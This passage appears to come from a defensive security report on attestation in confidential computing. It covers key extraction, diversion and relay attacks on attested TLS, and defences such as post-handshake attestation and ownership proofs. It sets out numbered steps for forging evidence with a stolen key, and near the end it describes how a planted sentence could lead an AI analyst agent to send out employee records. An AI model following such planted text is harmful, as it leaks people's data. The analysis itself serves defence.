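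Someone with this secret can calculate the chip's attestation key for any firmware version, including future ones, so updating the firmware doesn't make a compromised chip safe again. The WhatsApp app's improved check wouldn't catch the forgery either, because the version in the report would match the version in AMD's certificate.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts with a flaw it had already disclosed. But customers whose verifiers still accept Milan processors remain at risk. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so an enterprise can avoid this particular risk by requiring a later generation.

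### Diversion: one stolen key can imitate any server

A stolen attestation key can endanger people who never used the machine it came from. Most web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In its opening handshake, the two sides agree on encryption keys, and the server presents a certificate that names it. Attested TLS adds attestation to this protocol. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses designs in which the server sends evidence instead of its usual certificate. The client learns that approved software is running on a genuine chip, but not whose chip it is.

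An attacker could exploit this in the compliance application as follows.

1. The attacker buys a server of the right type and extracts its attestation key.
2. They use the key to sign evidence that an ordinary computer is a CVM running the analyst.
3. They redirect the enterprise's connection to that computer.
4. The enterprise finds a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and the expected measurement, and sends the employee records.

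This is a diversion attack, and it can work even if the cloud operator is honest and the analyst's real machine is intact. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura conclude that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could be enough to break the security of all attested TLS connections. Each machine whose evidence the enterprise would accept is a breaking set of one.

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, says the problem arises because the evidence doesn't identify the individual machine. Sardar reported it to the group responsible for the TLS standard in February 2025, months before WireTap and TEE.fail showed how cheaply an attacker could get the necessary key.

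### Relay attacks and CVE-2026-33697

In a relay attack, the evidence is genuine and fresh, but it comes from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. The attacker passes the client's nonce to the real CVM, collects its evidence and presents it as their own.

| Attack | Evidence the client receives | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old evidence from the right machine | A recording |
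| Diversion | Evidence signed with another machine's key | An attestation key from any accepted machine |
| Relay | Fresh evidence from a genuine machine | Usually the private key that the CVM uses to identify itself on connections |

A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying old evidence, but not from relaying fresh evidence from another machine. Many designs try to stop relay by including the CVM's public key in the evidence, so that an attacker can't use it without the matching private key. If that key leaks, the attacker can impersonate the CVM on new connections while the real CVM keeps supplying evidence.

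*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake. These use the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of them. Using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, the paper finds that none of the seven prevents relay.

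CVE-2026-33697 records this flaw in Cocos AI, which *TLS and TEEs* describes as a platform that lets several parties compute together securely. Sardar and colleagues reported it to the developers in October 2025, and the entry appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Another company, Privasys, abandoned the design in September 2026.

Sardar and colleagues considered two implementations still vulnerable that month, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's affected system as Private Processing for WhatsApp, the service that Trail of Bits audited.

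Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the score of 7.5 is higher than those of several attacks on the chips. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it can't include WireTap and TEE.fail, which have no CVE entry or score.

### Which connections resist relay?

Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence must cover a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The final key for application data doesn't exist yet during the handshake, so evidence sent then can't cover it. They doubt that any design can bind evidence to the application data during the handshake alone.

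*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that binds the evidence to the server's key share, a public value the server creates for a single connection. The client holds back its data until it has verified the evidence. An attacker who stole the server's long-lived certificate key could start a handshake with their own key share, but the evidence from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) wouldn't cover that share. If they forwarded the CVM's share instead, they couldn't read the traffic. The security proof assumes that the secret behind the share stays inside the CVM.

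*TEE Anchor* also defends designs that bind evidence to the server's certificate. It argues that relay attacks succeed against these designs only if the certificate's private key or the attestation key leaks. It treats leaks through software bugs as outside the TEE's scope, which leaves only physical attacks, which require access to the machine.

The disagreement is largely about which keys an attacker might steal. Sardar and colleagues include keys leaked through defective software and poor random numbers. They point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Many open-source TEE projects also write keys into their code or print secrets in their logs, so it seems unwise to assume that only a physical attack can expose a key.

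TLSLatch relies on a weaker assumption than the certificate designs because its secret is useful for only one connection. The seven bindings that failed don't appear to include TLSLatch's, so both results may be correct.

Companies with other designs say the flaw doesn't affect them. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), written for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues that the hardware and remote attestation are still sound. Anjuna uses attested key release before any connection exists, then builds the connection from the released secret. This should stop an attacker who can only relay messages, provided the secret is encrypted to a key covered by the evidence. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still forge the evidence and receive the secret.

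### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead. Both ends of the connection can then use its secret keys to calculate a value that nobody else can. The CVM has the chip produce evidence covering this value and a fresh nonce. Before sending any data, the client checks that the value in the evidence matches its own.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the CVM, and each connection produces a different value. If the client's connection produces 52 and the CVM's produces 17, the forwarded evidence contains 17 and the client rejects it. Even an attacker who has the CVM's certificate key can't make the two values match.

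In July 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, but work on a formal proof was still under way. The guidelines also present it as a defence against diversion, but for that the client must also check an ordinary certificate that names the server. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign evidence containing 52 and pass the comparison, but to pass the certificate check the attacker also needs that server's private key.

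### Revoking a stolen attestation key

A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a stolen attestation key, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject any evidence signed with that key. But someone has to notice the theft first. Forged evidence looks genuine, so an attacker who keeps the key private may never give anyone a reason to revoke it. If the maker does revoke it, the attacker can buy another server and repeat the attack.

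Revoking every vulnerable chip would stop the forgeries, but it would also shut out nearly all current servers. If an attacker has extracted an AMD chip's root secret, revoking the key for one firmware version isn't enough, because the attacker can calculate the keys for the other versions. *TEE Anchor* adds that revocation by the manufacturer can be slow, since someone has to report the problem and wait for the manufacturer to act.

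### Proving who owns the machine

If physical attacks are cheap and no hardware fix is coming, the enterprise needs to know where a machine is as well as what it is running. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began accepting only machines in known locations or with individually approved processors. Four schemes offer similar proof of a machine's location or its processor's identity.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Platforms | Main limitation |
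|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Intended only for cloud providers |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Depend on Intel's identifiers and software |
| DCEA | The cloud provider | TDX so far | Needs a second security component |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Someone must distribute the certificates |

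AMD lets a cloud provider's machines sign evidence with a key that AMD has certified for that provider, instead of the chip's own key. An outsider's machine wouldn't have the provider's key. Shen and Qin warn that the provider's key is only as secure as the chip's key, because the chip's key protects the provider's key during delivery.

In Intel's scheme, the owner takes the role that AMD has in its own scheme and signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in Intel's certificate. Intel includes the scheme in its standard attestation software.

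*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the processor, to record what a machine loads at startup. DCEA is designed to stop an operator from running a confidential virtual machine (CVM) at home while forwarding requests meant for the TPM to an honest machine in a data centre. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM and the CVM recorded matching measurements. When a customer rents a whole physical server, the CVM's evidence also covers the TPM's signing key.

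Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA prevents such attacks if nobody can forge the processor's signature. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has a key extracted by an attack like TEE.fail.

*TEE Anchor* handles a stolen key more directly. An organisation signs the unique number of each of its processors, and the verifier compares the signed number with the one in the machine's evidence. An attacker who extracts the key from their own processor fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor whose number the organisation hasn't signed. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the certificate it issued for that machine without waiting for the manufacturer.

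The check added 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX machine and 5.5 on an SGX machine. For comparison, a virtual TPM takes about 300 milliseconds to produce a signed report, and a TPM on a separate chip takes about 550. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Sardar and colleagues ask how a customer can learn which processor numbers are legitimate. *TEE Anchor* leaves others to distribute the certificates. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared public registry. It adds a machine only after a majority vote, based on evidence such as a visit by members. Such evidence is harder to fake but takes much more work to gather.

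### Trusting the people who guard the building

An ownership proof shows that a machine belongs to the cloud operator, but it doesn't rule out tampering by the operator's staff. The TCB therefore includes anyone who can enter the data centre and install an interposer, as well as the people who hire the guards and maintain the locks. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly include the data centre in the TCB, arguing that an operator caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

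This argument is reasonable for the company but weaker for its employees. A technician who sells one customer's records bears almost none of the company's losses, and a government could order the operator to cooperate whatever the effect on its business. Someone could also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. *TEE Anchor* makes the organisation responsible for its own supply chain, while DCEA assumes machines arrive uncompromised.

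The enterprise still trusts fewer people than it would on an ordinary server. TEE.fail requires both an interposer and control of the host's operating system. If technicians who can open the servers don't also administer them, no technician can carry out the attack alone, but a technician and an administrator together form a breaking set. The enterprise can ask for this separation in its contract, but attestation can't show that the operator maintains it.

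The number of machines the ownership proof covers also matters. Suppose each machine's attestation key has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others.

| Evidence the enterprise accepts | Machines | Chance that at least one key is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine chip of the right type | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| Any such chip the cloud operator owns | 10,000 | 1.0% |
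| Three particular chips | 3 | 0.0003% |

The first row is too optimistic, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its key instead of waiting for a theft. The second row still allows diversion within the operator's fleet, so a dishonest technician in one city could imitate a machine in another. Naming particular chips prevents this, but then the operator can't move an agent to a spare machine without the enterprise's approval.

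### Agents spread over many hosts

In the five-agent application, the enterprise can check that the machines running the analyst, retrieval and release agents belong to its cloud operator. For the screening vendor's machine, it has to decide whether to trust the vendor's data centre as well. If the vendor passes names to another company's agent, that agent may run in yet another data centre, one the enterprise doesn't know about.

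Spreading the agents across more buildings means relying on more guards. Putting them all in one building makes a break-in less likely, but a single break-in could then expose all of them, as with a shared CVM, and a power cut could stop them all.

Spreading agents across machines also adds connections to check. If five agents, each on its own machine, all verify one another, they make 20 checks. Running these one after another would add about a tenth of a second with *TEE Anchor*, which takes about 5 milliseconds per check. Twenty reports from a virtual TPM would take about six seconds. That delay hardly matters for agents that stay connected all day, but it could matter for helpers that exist for only a few seconds.

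Agents on different hosts shouldn't share a master key. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. If all the enterprise's agents shared the storage key, an attacker who compromised a machine in the least guarded building could expose every record.

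An attacker may also gain more by imitating an agent other than the one that holds the records. If they divert the analyst's connection to a false release agent, that agent can approve every outgoing message, and a planted sentence can then make the analyst send the records out. The enterprise should therefore require ownership proof from the release agent as well as from agents that receive the records. The reporting agent doesn't need it because it sees only timestamps.
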